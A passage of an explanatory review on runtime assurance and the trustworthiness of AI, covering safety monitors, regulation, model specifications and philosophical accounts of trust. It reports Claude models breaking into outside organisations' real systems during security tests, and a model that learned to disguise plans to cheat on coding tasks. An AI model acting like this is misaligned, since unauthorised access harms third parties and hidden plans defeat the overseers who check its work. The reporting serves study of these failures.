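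- A monitor of unfamiliar inputs measures properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- A monitor of model errors compares numbers inside the model with those it produced when its answers were right.

The model made an error in about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images with errors, but also 39% of the images the model had handled correctly. Each kind of monitor caught some errors the others missed, so adding monitors raised both figures.

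Results on deliberately spoiled images were more extreme. With light visual noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. With a medium frosted blur, it caught about 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

Checking several consecutive moments slightly reduces a monitor's false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector that uses laser scans of traffic. When set to catch 95% of the scans in which the detector missed something, a single-scan monitor raised false alarms on 82% of the scans in which it missed nothing. Using four scans in sequence reduced this to 76%. When the target was lowered to half the failures, false alarms fell to 24%.

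The best recent result for detecting people comes from a monitor trained to predict when a detector will miss someone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) compare the detector's internal numbers with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treat disagreement as a warning. With the monitor set to reject about 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all the images. Ordinary monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs barely improved on 64.3%, probably because a detector often misses people in familiar scenes.

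The improvement was much smaller in bad weather, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of images, but its results average 34% across six of them, including sketches and cartoons. A forklift maker should therefore rely more on the weather figure than on the headline figure.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high to control a brake. A camera taking 15 images a second produces 432,000 in an eight-hour shift, so each truck would have about 21,600 false alarms. The share of flagged images could still be useful as a trend. If it rose from 5% to 12% in a week, the maker would have reason to review the footage, even though most of the alarms were false.

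A monitor's alarm threshold can go out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in the data that isn't dangerous may still invalidate the measurements engineers used to set the threshold. For example, a brighter warehouse lamp might make people easier to detect but still set off the monitor all day.

### What a monitor costs on a small device

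The computing time a monitor adds depends mostly on whether it reuses the detector's own calculations. TRIM's final stage takes 0.159 ms on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues timed the stage before it at under 1 ms, but on a powerful desktop graphics card, so the total time on a forklift's chip is unknown. *RAPT* (2026), a monitor for humanoid robots, takes 1.63 ms of a 20 ms control cycle.

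Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor needs far more resources because it runs a second large model beside the detector. That model's 86 million parameters take up 86 MB at one byte each, which is much more memory than many small devices have. They acknowledge the significant overhead and suggest checking only some of the images.

In the forklift illustration, the truck stops in 3.9 m on a floor that allows braking at 1.5 m/s². This leaves a margin of 0.1 m, which the truck covers in 0.033 s at full speed, so a monitor that delayed the brake command by 40 ms would make the truck violate the requirement being monitored. The maker could instead run the monitor after the braking decision, but the extra computation would still heat the chip.

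### Handing over to a simple controller

A warning is useful only if it leads to a safe response. In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine in normal conditions. When a check fails, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the forklift's simple controller is a short program that brakes when a laser scanner detects anything ahead, with a delay of 0.1 s. At 3 m/s, on a floor that allows braking at 1.5 m/s², the forklift travels 0.3 m during the delay and 3 m while braking, so it needs 3.3 m to stop. If the controller takes over when an obstacle is 3 m away, the forklift hits it at just under 1 m/s, even though the program works exactly as proved.

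The maker couldn't use this program all the time, because the truck would stop for every pallet it was sent to collect. A limitation like this is usually why a system has the complex controller.

Choosing the fallback is harder than verifying it. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. An underwater survey vehicle reduces its speed to zero if it can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, and a currency-trading system skips the trade. Stopping seems reasonable in open water. Skipping a trade protects a customer from acting on stale prices, but it could be expensive for someone trying to sell a falling currency.

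No single action is safe in every situation. A forklift may drop a raised load if it stops hard, but may not stop in time if it brakes gently. It could also come to rest across a fire exit. Cruise's car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre when it dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars blocked roads while waiting for help.

The maker can choose different fallbacks for different conditions, such as gentle braking when the forks are up. But the truck then has to detect which condition it is in, and the fallback may have started because of a sensor fault. Each fallback therefore needs its own list of conditions in which it is safe.

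### Requirements that allow degrees of fulfilment

Some requirements can be relaxed for a while without hurting anyone. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) presents a language that lets engineers specify which ones, and how. They begin with an ordinary list of things the system "shall" do and decide which requirements must always hold. These invariants stay unchanged, but any other requirement can include a phrase such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to" a given number.

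Each relaxed requirement also has four entries:

- ENV names the conditions that matter.
- MON names what the system can actually observe.
- REL explains how the observations reveal the conditions.
- DEP lists the other requirements that the relaxation affects.

For the forklift, braking within 0.3 s would be an invariant, but the forklift could be required to send its footage "as close as possible to" once an hour. ENV would be the quality of the wireless link, MON the signal strength, and REL the rule for estimating link quality from signal strength. DEP would record that late footage delays the crouching count.

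The phrases have a mathematical meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In Whittle and colleagues' example of "roughly 2", 2.0 qualifies fully, anything below 1.5 or above 2.5 doesn't qualify at all, and numbers in between qualify partly.

*RELAX* tested its language on paper by rewriting requirements for a smart home that looks after Mary, a 65-year-old widow. The description of the home came from a research institute, which had written it for another purpose. One requirement was for the home to ensure that Mary drank enough. The relaxed version requires her intake to be "as close as possible to" the minimum and to reach the minimum "eventually". Relaxing a requirement in this way can make it untestable. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a tester could never say that the home had failed, even though the paper calls the function life-critical. A limit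 such as "within 12 hours" would fix this. A later journal version of *RELAX* also illustrates the language with smart homes.

### Safety cases that change during operation

If a system changes, its safety argument has to change too. ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, automates part of this. Before release, engineers verify the software that will make the changes and write a safety case with gaps for facts they can't know yet. During operation, the software measures those facts, checks which configurations meet the requirements, switches to the best one, and fills the gaps with the results. It keeps every version, so an auditor can see what justified each change.

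They tested it on the simulated underwater vehicle, which had three sensors. For every 10 m, the vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on them. When one sensor slowed down, the software switched to another and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 m/s. With its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 m. In a prototype of the trading system, the software chose among 64 combinations of online services.

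Checking the options took less than 2 s in both cases, but this was on a laptop, and nobody had tried the method in the real world. The method assumes that the requirements are right and that the system it controls works correctly, so it would not have helped the kneeling worker. It also needs a mathematical model that predicts how each configuration will perform, which the forklift maker has for stopping distances but not for the detector's mistakes.

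Later work addresses learned components more directly. Herd and Heinemann attach indicators to individual claims and update the confidence in each claim during operation. Confidence grows slowly while an indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when it doesn't. Strict probability theory would not produce such a sharp drop, but they chose a fast reaction over exact statistics. They demonstrated this with a detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator, where the indicator was the share of cones the detector missed. Measuring that share requires the position of every cone, which is available in a simulator but not on a real road, so a real car would need a different indicator.

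*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating safety cases during operation are often poorly connected to the verification done before release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and a lack of common standards. For 50 forklifts, a monthly meeting to compare the table of assumptions with the latest measurements might work better than software that rewrites the argument.

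### Preferences that nobody can settle in advance

The requirements discussed so far have a right answer, which changes with the facts. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that ethical requirements are different because people disagree about them, change their minds, and interpret them differently even when they are written down.

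Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the place and who is asked. Aviation safety rules, however, are not negotiable. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they call such fixed legal and safety limits "hard ethics" and the choices that remain within them "soft ethics".

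They conclude that designers should write "ethical meta-requirements" for the soft part. Designers would specify how the drone collects people's preferences, detects conflicts between them, revises its settings and stays within the hard limits, rather than fixing how often it flies. The drone would also have to record the reasons for each decision. In the forklift example, timely braking would be a hard limit, while pickers and managers could keep adjusting how long the trucks store footage of people at work.

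The paper sets out a research programme, not a working method. It leaves open how to represent affected people who don't take part, and how to stop someone manipulating the system with false preferences. For example, a manager who can submit 50 responses may count for more than a cleaner who never hears of the consultation.

### Who judges a system that revises its own requirements?

If a system can change its own requirements, people may have no fixed standard for judging it. *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (2026) describes a small case. A temperature-control system breaks its requirement because the room can be outside the comfort range when automatic mode starts. An automated adviser considers restricting what users can do, but instead relaxes the requirement by adding a grace period, partly because the system normally takes 15 to 20 minutes to reach the range.

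This is sensible for a living room, but the standard now partly reflects what the system was already doing. A forklift system with the same freedom could respond to the new shelves by raising its permitted miss rate to 5.5 in 10,000, and then report that it met its requirements.

Defenders can reply that an inspector can judge the system by the requirements that stay fixed, such as the invariants in RELAX and the hard limits in Autili and colleagues' work. This answers the objection for the forklift's miss rate, provided that a person sets the limit and the system can't change it. It helps less with the soft requirements, because a maker could set the hard limits so loosely that the soft requirements can still vary a lot.

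They can also say that the procedure for making changes is itself a fixed standard. Before release, an inspector could test whether the system ever changes a setting without the required approval or goes outside the permitted range. But a system can follow a fair procedure and still produce a bad result, so someone has to check the results too. With a complete record, the inspector can compare the system's current behaviour with both the original requirement and the latest one.

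The compromise of letting a system make its limits stricter but never looser isn't always safe. A forklift that lowers its permitted miss rate will brake more often for shadows, and hard stops injure people too. The objection therefore seems right about safety limits, which people should set and change, but much weaker for matters such as footage storage, where a fixed answer would mainly favour whoever wrote it.

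### What the law requires after release

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The provider must explain how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Incident reports are lagging indicators, so a plan that relied on them alone would have the same weakness as counting the forklift's misses.

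The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret the definition.

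The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more experience with changes approved in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

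This practice predates the law. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan of this kind for future modifications.

The 2022 law allows a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't release an inadequate device and promise to improve it. Even so, a plan with poorly chosen pass marks can let through an update that makes the device worse for some people. Suppose the forklift maker's plan allowed any retrained model that missed at most 1 in 10,000 people in each posture. An update that raised the miss rate for standing people from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 would pass. To stop it, the plan would also have to require that no group's miss rate get noticeably worse, and testing that for every update could take tens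 of thousands of encounters.

### Changes nobody thought to watch for

All these methods depend on someone choosing what to measure, which changes to allow or which limits to fix. In the forklift example, the crouching count exists because the maker knew posture mattered. A reviewer who only marks people as standing or crouching won't record that some have started wearing reflective rain capes.

The reviewer could also write down anything unusual. If 1% of encounters involved a rain cape, a week's footage would have an 87% chance of including at least one. The pickers could report near misses, and a rise in flagged images might prompt someone to look more closely.

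None of this works well for very rare events. A situation that makes up 1 encounter in 10,000 occurs about once a year across the whole fleet. If the device misses the person every time, that situation alone uses up the entire permitted miss rate, and the first recording of it may be footage of an accident.

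## Systems with no single fixed purpose

The camera in the forklift example has one job, even when the warehouse changes. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no specific task until somebody gives it one. Companies also use these models to run agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files or using websites. "Predefined goals" is an awkward standard for such systems because users supply most of the goals at runtime.

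### Goals that arrive with each request

Suppose the warehouse in the illustration also subscribes to an assistant built on a general-purpose model whose developer never considered forklifts. The formula for the camera's permitted miss rate, p ≤ T/(N × q), still applies. For the assistant, p is the share of answers that are wrong, N is the number of requests a year, and q is the share of wrong answers that cause a serious injury. T, the maximum number of serious injuries allowed a year, is again 0.1 for each task.

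| Task (illustration) | Requests a year | Errors that cause serious injury | Permitted error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting emails to customers | 10,000 | Practically none | No limit on safety grounds |
| Answering mechanics' questions about brakes | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Planning which aisles are for trucks and which for pickers | 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 |

The developer could measure the model's error rate on each of a thousand tasks and still not know whether any of the rates was low enough, because N and q depend on the warehouse. Even the warehouse's staff may not know these values until they have used the assistant for months.

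The operating conditions are just as open. A mechanic might type a question, photograph a worn brake pad or paste in a page of a Polish manual. Hazards are also harder to list. The camera device has one control action, braking, and engineers can ask how braking could be unsafe. An agent with access to email, files and the shift planner can take any action those tools allow, and how dangerous an action is depends on what someone asks the agent to do.

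### How the AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act deals with this by regulating the model separately from its uses. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties requires the provider to show that the model is good enough for a particular job.

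Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Once the rules for recruitment systems apply in December 2027, the warehouse in the illustration would probably have to manage the risks and assess conformity itself if it set up its assistant to rank job applicants.

This puts the duty on the party that knows how the system will be used. But the warehouse can't retrain the model and knows little about how its developer trained it. The original provider has to supply information and technical help, unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore avoid much of the work by adding a sentence to its terms of use, even if its customers kept using the system to rank applicants.

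### Behaviour documents as goals written in advance

Developers can't list the tasks, but they can write down how a model should behave in any task. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of this kind. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
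- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency means helping people to understand their options and make their own decisions.
- Care means considering the situation of everyone affected, keeping to social and professional norms, and producing reliable work.

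OpenAI relies on values because instructions don't cover every situation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". They also have to stay faithful to human oversight.

A model could use its judgement to overrule people. Under the Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may raise considerations the user has missed but must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. For instance, it can warn someone who is about to send an angry email, but the person decides whether to send it.

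A chain of command determines which instructions apply. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

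In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models, which aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). In a Reuters interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

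Both documents resemble the list of goals the definition requires, and in each case the company that sells the product wrote the document. Some parts are easier to check than others.

| Statement | A test someone could run | What the test leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: do not get round a restriction by delegating | Forbid a step, give the model a second agent to work with, and count how often it passes the step on | Restrictions that a user implies without stating |
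| OpenAI: act with care | Have reviewers grade finished work | Whether reviewers agree on what care requires |
| Microsoft: accept shutdown | Order a stop at random points in long tasks | Whether the model would also stop in situations unlike the test |
| Microsoft: fail rather than break the rules | Set tasks that nobody can finish within the rules | How many ordinary tasks the model abandons needlessly |

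Microsoft's ranking gives testers clearer answers when finishing a job conflicts with obeying a person. But a model that abandoned every task would pass the last test in the table, so testers also have to count completed tasks. The ranking also doesn't settle what to do when two people with authority disagree. OpenAI's chain of command is more useful there, provided the two people are at different levels.

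OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts for an earlier version of its Spec to test how well models follow each principle, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. These prompts can give a score, but somebody still has to choose the pass mark. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the current Spec. On a literal reading of the definition, they have therefore not reached their predefined goals. That seems too harsh, because the Spec describes what the company is working towards, but without a pass mark nobody can say how large a shortfall is acceptable.

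### When two principles conflict

The five values often conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such conflicts. They began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found Claude expressing in conversations with users. They paired the values and had language models write more than 300,000 requests in which an answer couldn't fully satisfy both, including versions worded to favour one side.

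Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. The researchers used a model to score how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement by the spread of the twelve scores. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

The team checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the documents. All five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often where the models disagreed strongly. One explanation is that some requests bring two principles into conflict, so any answer breaks one of them. For example, assuming that a user means well can conflict with safety restrictions when a request has both a legitimate use and a dangerous one.

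It was also hard to judge whether a given answer complied with the Spec. Three models acted as judges, and their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful judges disagree that much about whether an answer meets the goal, the goal can't yet be checked the way a stopping distance can.

In the study, models wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers, so they may all miss the same problems. The researchers chose difficult requests, so the counts don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Models from different companies may also give different answers simply because their makers want different things, and twelve models that give the same answer could all be wrong. Still, the method finds weak passages with little effort, and a developer could run it before training a model on a new document.

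OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, but the new examples may not help much with hard cases. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions change by change, welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. He mainly criticises the added examples, because many have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the principles really conflict. Repeating the stress test on the new version would settle the question better than one critic's reading.

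### Right eight times out of ten

People who build systems with these models use a simpler standard. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. They converged on one definition: a trustworthy system consistently does what it is supposed to do, "nothing more, nothing less", in the words of a telecoms architect.

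The last part is the hardest to show for an agent. The forklift device meets it almost automatically because it can only send a brake command. For an agent that can write files and send messages, there is no end to the things it should not do, and a tester can try only some of them.

Consistency is difficult too, because a generative model can give different answers to the same question. A development lead at an aviation company, where AI writes 22% of the production code, described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

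Suppose a mechanic gets 100 answers about brakes from an AI assistant and 20 are wrong. To find the 20, the mechanic has to check all 100, and if each check takes as long as looking up the answer in the manual, the assistant has saved no time. If something reliably narrowed the possible errors to 30 answers, the mechanic could leave the other 70 unchecked. Higher average accuracy doesn't narrow them down. With a model that is right 95 times out of 100, the mechanic still has 100 answers to check and is more likely to stop checking.

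Agents make the problem worse because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes a ten-step task correctly about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time. Agents can do better by testing their own work, but only where a test exists.

Bosch and colleagues found four ways of coping, and many organisations mix them:

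- Some measure outcomes and correct the system as they go. This works well when a crew-planning system is dealing with today's delays and poorly when it is drawing up next month's rota, because mistakes take weeks to appear.
- Some rely on staged tests and risk analysis. An engineer described a $5 million underwater vehicle that went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop, because the team had extended its autonomy without repeating the controlled tests.
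- Some accept variation within a margin. A defence architect could live with changes in wording as long as the facts underneath were correct, and let agents try repeatedly until a result fell within the permitted error.
- Some contain the model by limiting what it can reach.

An architect working on driver assistance said, "We don't have trustworthiness at all". The target for these systems is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and the architect said the field lacked the tools to argue that a system meets it.

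The researchers chose interviewees for the variety of their experience, partly through their own professional networks, so the answers can't show how common each view is. They used language models to help summarise the interviews, but checked the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts. Most of the discussion concerned AI that helps people write software, which is only one use of these models. The shared definition is probably sound anyway, since it is close to what engineers require of any machine, but it doesn't specify who decides what the system is "supposed" to do.

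### A simulation connected to the internet

In the Zave–Jackson model, a system can follow its specification and still cause harm if a domain assumption is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet.

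The test was required not to harm anyone outside it, and the argument that it would meet this requirement relied on the test environment being closed. Breaking into systems is a normal part of the exercise in a closed environment, but this one had an open connection, so the same actions affected people outside the test.

The wet floor in the forklift illustration is partly similar, but the truck could not detect the water. The models did have evidence that their surroundings were real, and Anthropic found that they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. An earlier post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

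Correcting the assumption would therefore have solved only part of the problem. In a separate incident mentioned in the same post, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A check that the network was closed would have prevented the first four incidents but not that one. All five involved models running without the cyber-misuse safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, so they are weak evidence about how often a released model would act this way.

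The failures were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

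OpenAI's new Spec has a rule that would make a model rely less on such an assumption. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation. The protection then comes from the specification rather than the environment. The exception is a weakness, because a tester who mistakenly believes the network is closed might tell the model that the effects aren't real. Mowshowitz also asks why the rule mentions only side effects. In a security test, access to the target is the direct effect the tester asked for, so a model could follow the wording and still break into a stranger's system.

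### Giving each deployment a purpose

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries gathered to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It divides the development of a trustworthy general-purpose system into four jobs. Developers specify the behaviour they want, validate that this behaviour is what users or society need, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. The kneeling picker was a failure of validation, and the stress test of the Model Spec is an attempt at validation before anyone gets hurt.

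General-purpose models make each job harder. Even one person's preferences change and contradict each other. Song and colleagues call disagreement between people a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", although institutions such as voting can manage it. Training against a fault can also hide it, just as a score can stop tracking its goal. They describe a developer who trained a model not to plan to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to disguise the plans. They also conclude that current verification methods can't give strong quantitative assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

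Narrowing the system makes all four jobs smaller. Song and colleagues distinguish autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argue that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but easy to control because it can do little besides mow. One of their research directions is to strip a general model of knowledge and behaviour outside a chosen domain. A deployer can often more simply restrict the model's tools, data and users without changing the model.

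In the illustration, the warehouse could set up an assistant that only answers mechanics' questions about brakes. It could read the service manual and fill in a repair form, but would have no connection to the trucks or the shift planner. The permitted error rate is 1 in 200, so by the rule of three the assistant must answer 600 varied and independent test questions without an error. Two mechanics could probably write and mark those in a few weeks, whereas nobody could say which questions to write for an assistant that is allowed to do anything.

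However, the work grows with every purpose. Ten assistants that each used up an allowance of 0.1 would together cause one serious injury a year. To keep the total at 0.1, the warehouse would have to divide the allowance among them. If each got an equal share of 0.01, the brake assistant could make only 1 error in 2,000 answers, and its test would need 6,000 questions.

Narrowing also gives up much of what people pay for. A mechanic whose question falls just outside the permitted subject may ask a chatbot on a private phone, where the warehouse has no tests, limits or records. A government IT specialist interviewed by Bosch and colleagues raised this risk of "shadow IT", software that staff use without approval. A restriction that is too tight can therefore move the danger somewhere less visible, as happened when needless stops led drivers to tape over the camera.

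Restricting what an assistant can do is easiest to justify where a mistake can injure someone. The warehouse could leave email drafting unrestricted and limit the assistants that deal with brakes and aisles. Someone would still have to notice when a harmless task becomes dangerous, such as when an email tells a visiting contractor which aisles are free of trucks.

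## Whether meeting its goals makes a system trustworthy

If the forklift device in the illustration passes its tests and stays within its limits, it is reliable in the conditions its maker has stated. Many philosophers would say that this doesn't make it trustworthy, because they treat trust as reliance plus something extra. For example, people rely on the corner shop to be there tomorrow, but they would feel disappointed rather than betrayed if the owner retired. If only people can have that something extra, no test could show that a machine is trustworthy, and Wang and colleagues' definition, which asks for goals met and risks minimised, would describe only reliability. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that machines can be trustworthy.

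### Obligations that come from functions

Two philosophers, Annette Baier and Nancy Potter, tied trustworthiness to motive or character. Baier held that trustworthy people keep their commitments out of goodwill towards those who trust them, and Potter held that trustworthiness is a virtue. Simion and Kelp reject both goodwill and virtue as conditions for trustworthy AI. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and they would not take back a "yes" on learning that the car has no will or character.

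They instead define something as trustworthy to do X to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations to do X. An AI system gets its obligations from its functions, which can be of two kinds. A design function is what the designer intended the system to do. An etiological function comes from a history of success. For example, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so benefited their owners, which is why a heart that doesn't pump is a bad one. A knife has both kinds of function, since its designer meant it to cut and people keep making knives because earlier knives cut well.

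Trustworthiness comes in degrees on this account, but people also call things trustworthy without qualification. Simion and Kelp explain this with a threshold that depends on the context. Let S be the set of tasks that matter to the people speaking, d(X) the strength of the system's disposition to meet its obligations in task X, and t(X) the strength they require. The system is trustworthy in that context if

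d(X) ≥ t(X) for every X in S

A doctor's patients and a hospital's backers may have different tasks in mind when they call the doctor trustworthy. In the forklift illustration, the manager might use the word to mean that the device brakes for people in the aisles and doesn't stop for shadows, while the pickers use it to mean that the device brakes for anyone standing, kneeling or lying down. Both could then be right when the manager calls the device trustworthy and the pickers say it isn't.

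The account also explains why official lists of what makes AI trustworthy include certain properties. A property belongs on the list for a given system if the system needs it to meet its obligations. Credit-scoring software should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know what to change. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system is less obliged to explain its results to patients, since most could not follow the explanation. This is debatable, because a doctor might follow it and act on it.

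### A cancer detector that works as designed

Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness also doesn't require goodwill. In her view, trustworthy people avoid commitments they won't fulfil, whatever their motives. A machine can't commit itself to anything, but one could treat its design plan as a list of commitments. That would be very close to defining trustworthiness by predefined goals.

Simion and Kelp's counterexample is a cancer detector with a design flaw that prevents it from recognising the simplest, most common tumours. It does everything in its design plan, so it would be considered just as trustworthy as a detector that finds them. They also imagine a detector whose design includes a line that makes the software crash whenever it encounters such a tumour, and this detector would count as trustworthy too.

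On Hawley's account, taking on a role brings further commitments, so perhaps anything sold as a cancer detector is committed to finding common tumours. Simion and Kelp answer that this extra commitment can't come from design, because a particular product has a design plan but the general category "cancer detector" does not. They add that, on Hawley's account, a system could count as trustworthy by avoiding commitments. For example, a self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

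Their solution is to use the product's history. Cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so recognising tumours is an etiological function. This function overrides the design when the two conflict, so the flawed detector fails its obligations even though it follows its design.

This provides a way to check the goals themselves, which Wang and colleagues' definition lacks. If warehouses buy braking devices because earlier ones protected people in every posture, a maker can't excuse a device's failure to detect a kneeling worker by saying it was designed only for upright adults. But if no earlier device ever detected kneeling people, detecting them can't be why such devices exist, and their history gives no reason to require it. The first product of a new kind has no history, only its designer's intentions. The result also depends on which category someone chooses,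 since the same device could fail as a "brake for people" and pass as a "brake for upright adults". The test can therefore identify a product that is worse than its predecessors, but it is much less useful when a whole industry has overlooked the same people.

### A recommender that does its job

YouTube's recommender system chooses videos that will keep people watching. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, cites research suggesting that this has led it to recommend a disproportionate number of conspiracy videos. If keeping people watching is its function, a recommender that does so perfectly is maximally trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account, a result Carter considers unacceptable.

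They could avoid it by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces. But AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, is designed to produce useful code rather than accurate representations. It would then fail to qualify as trustworthy for the same reason as the recommender, although the two seem very different.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to Carter and three other critics, including Rune Nyrup, who raised the same problem. They refuse to restrict the functions and accept that the recommender can be maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching. They say it is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories because it has no such function. They compare it with a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out a killing when the boss orders one. The act is abhorrent, but being ready to do it makes someone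 a more trustworthy member of the gang. They conclude that moral norms may give people reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

The reply works for the full phrase "trustworthy at keeping people watching", which is odd but shouldn't mislead anyone. It works less well for "trustworthy" alone, because a viewer who asks whether the recommender is trustworthy isn't asking how well it serves YouTube. Simion and Kelp's original paper could handle this, because when speakers mention no role, it lets their interests determine which tasks count. Viewers want recommendations that don't mislead them, so they could deny that the system is trustworthy. The later reply mentions this unqualified sense but assesses the recommender only in its role.

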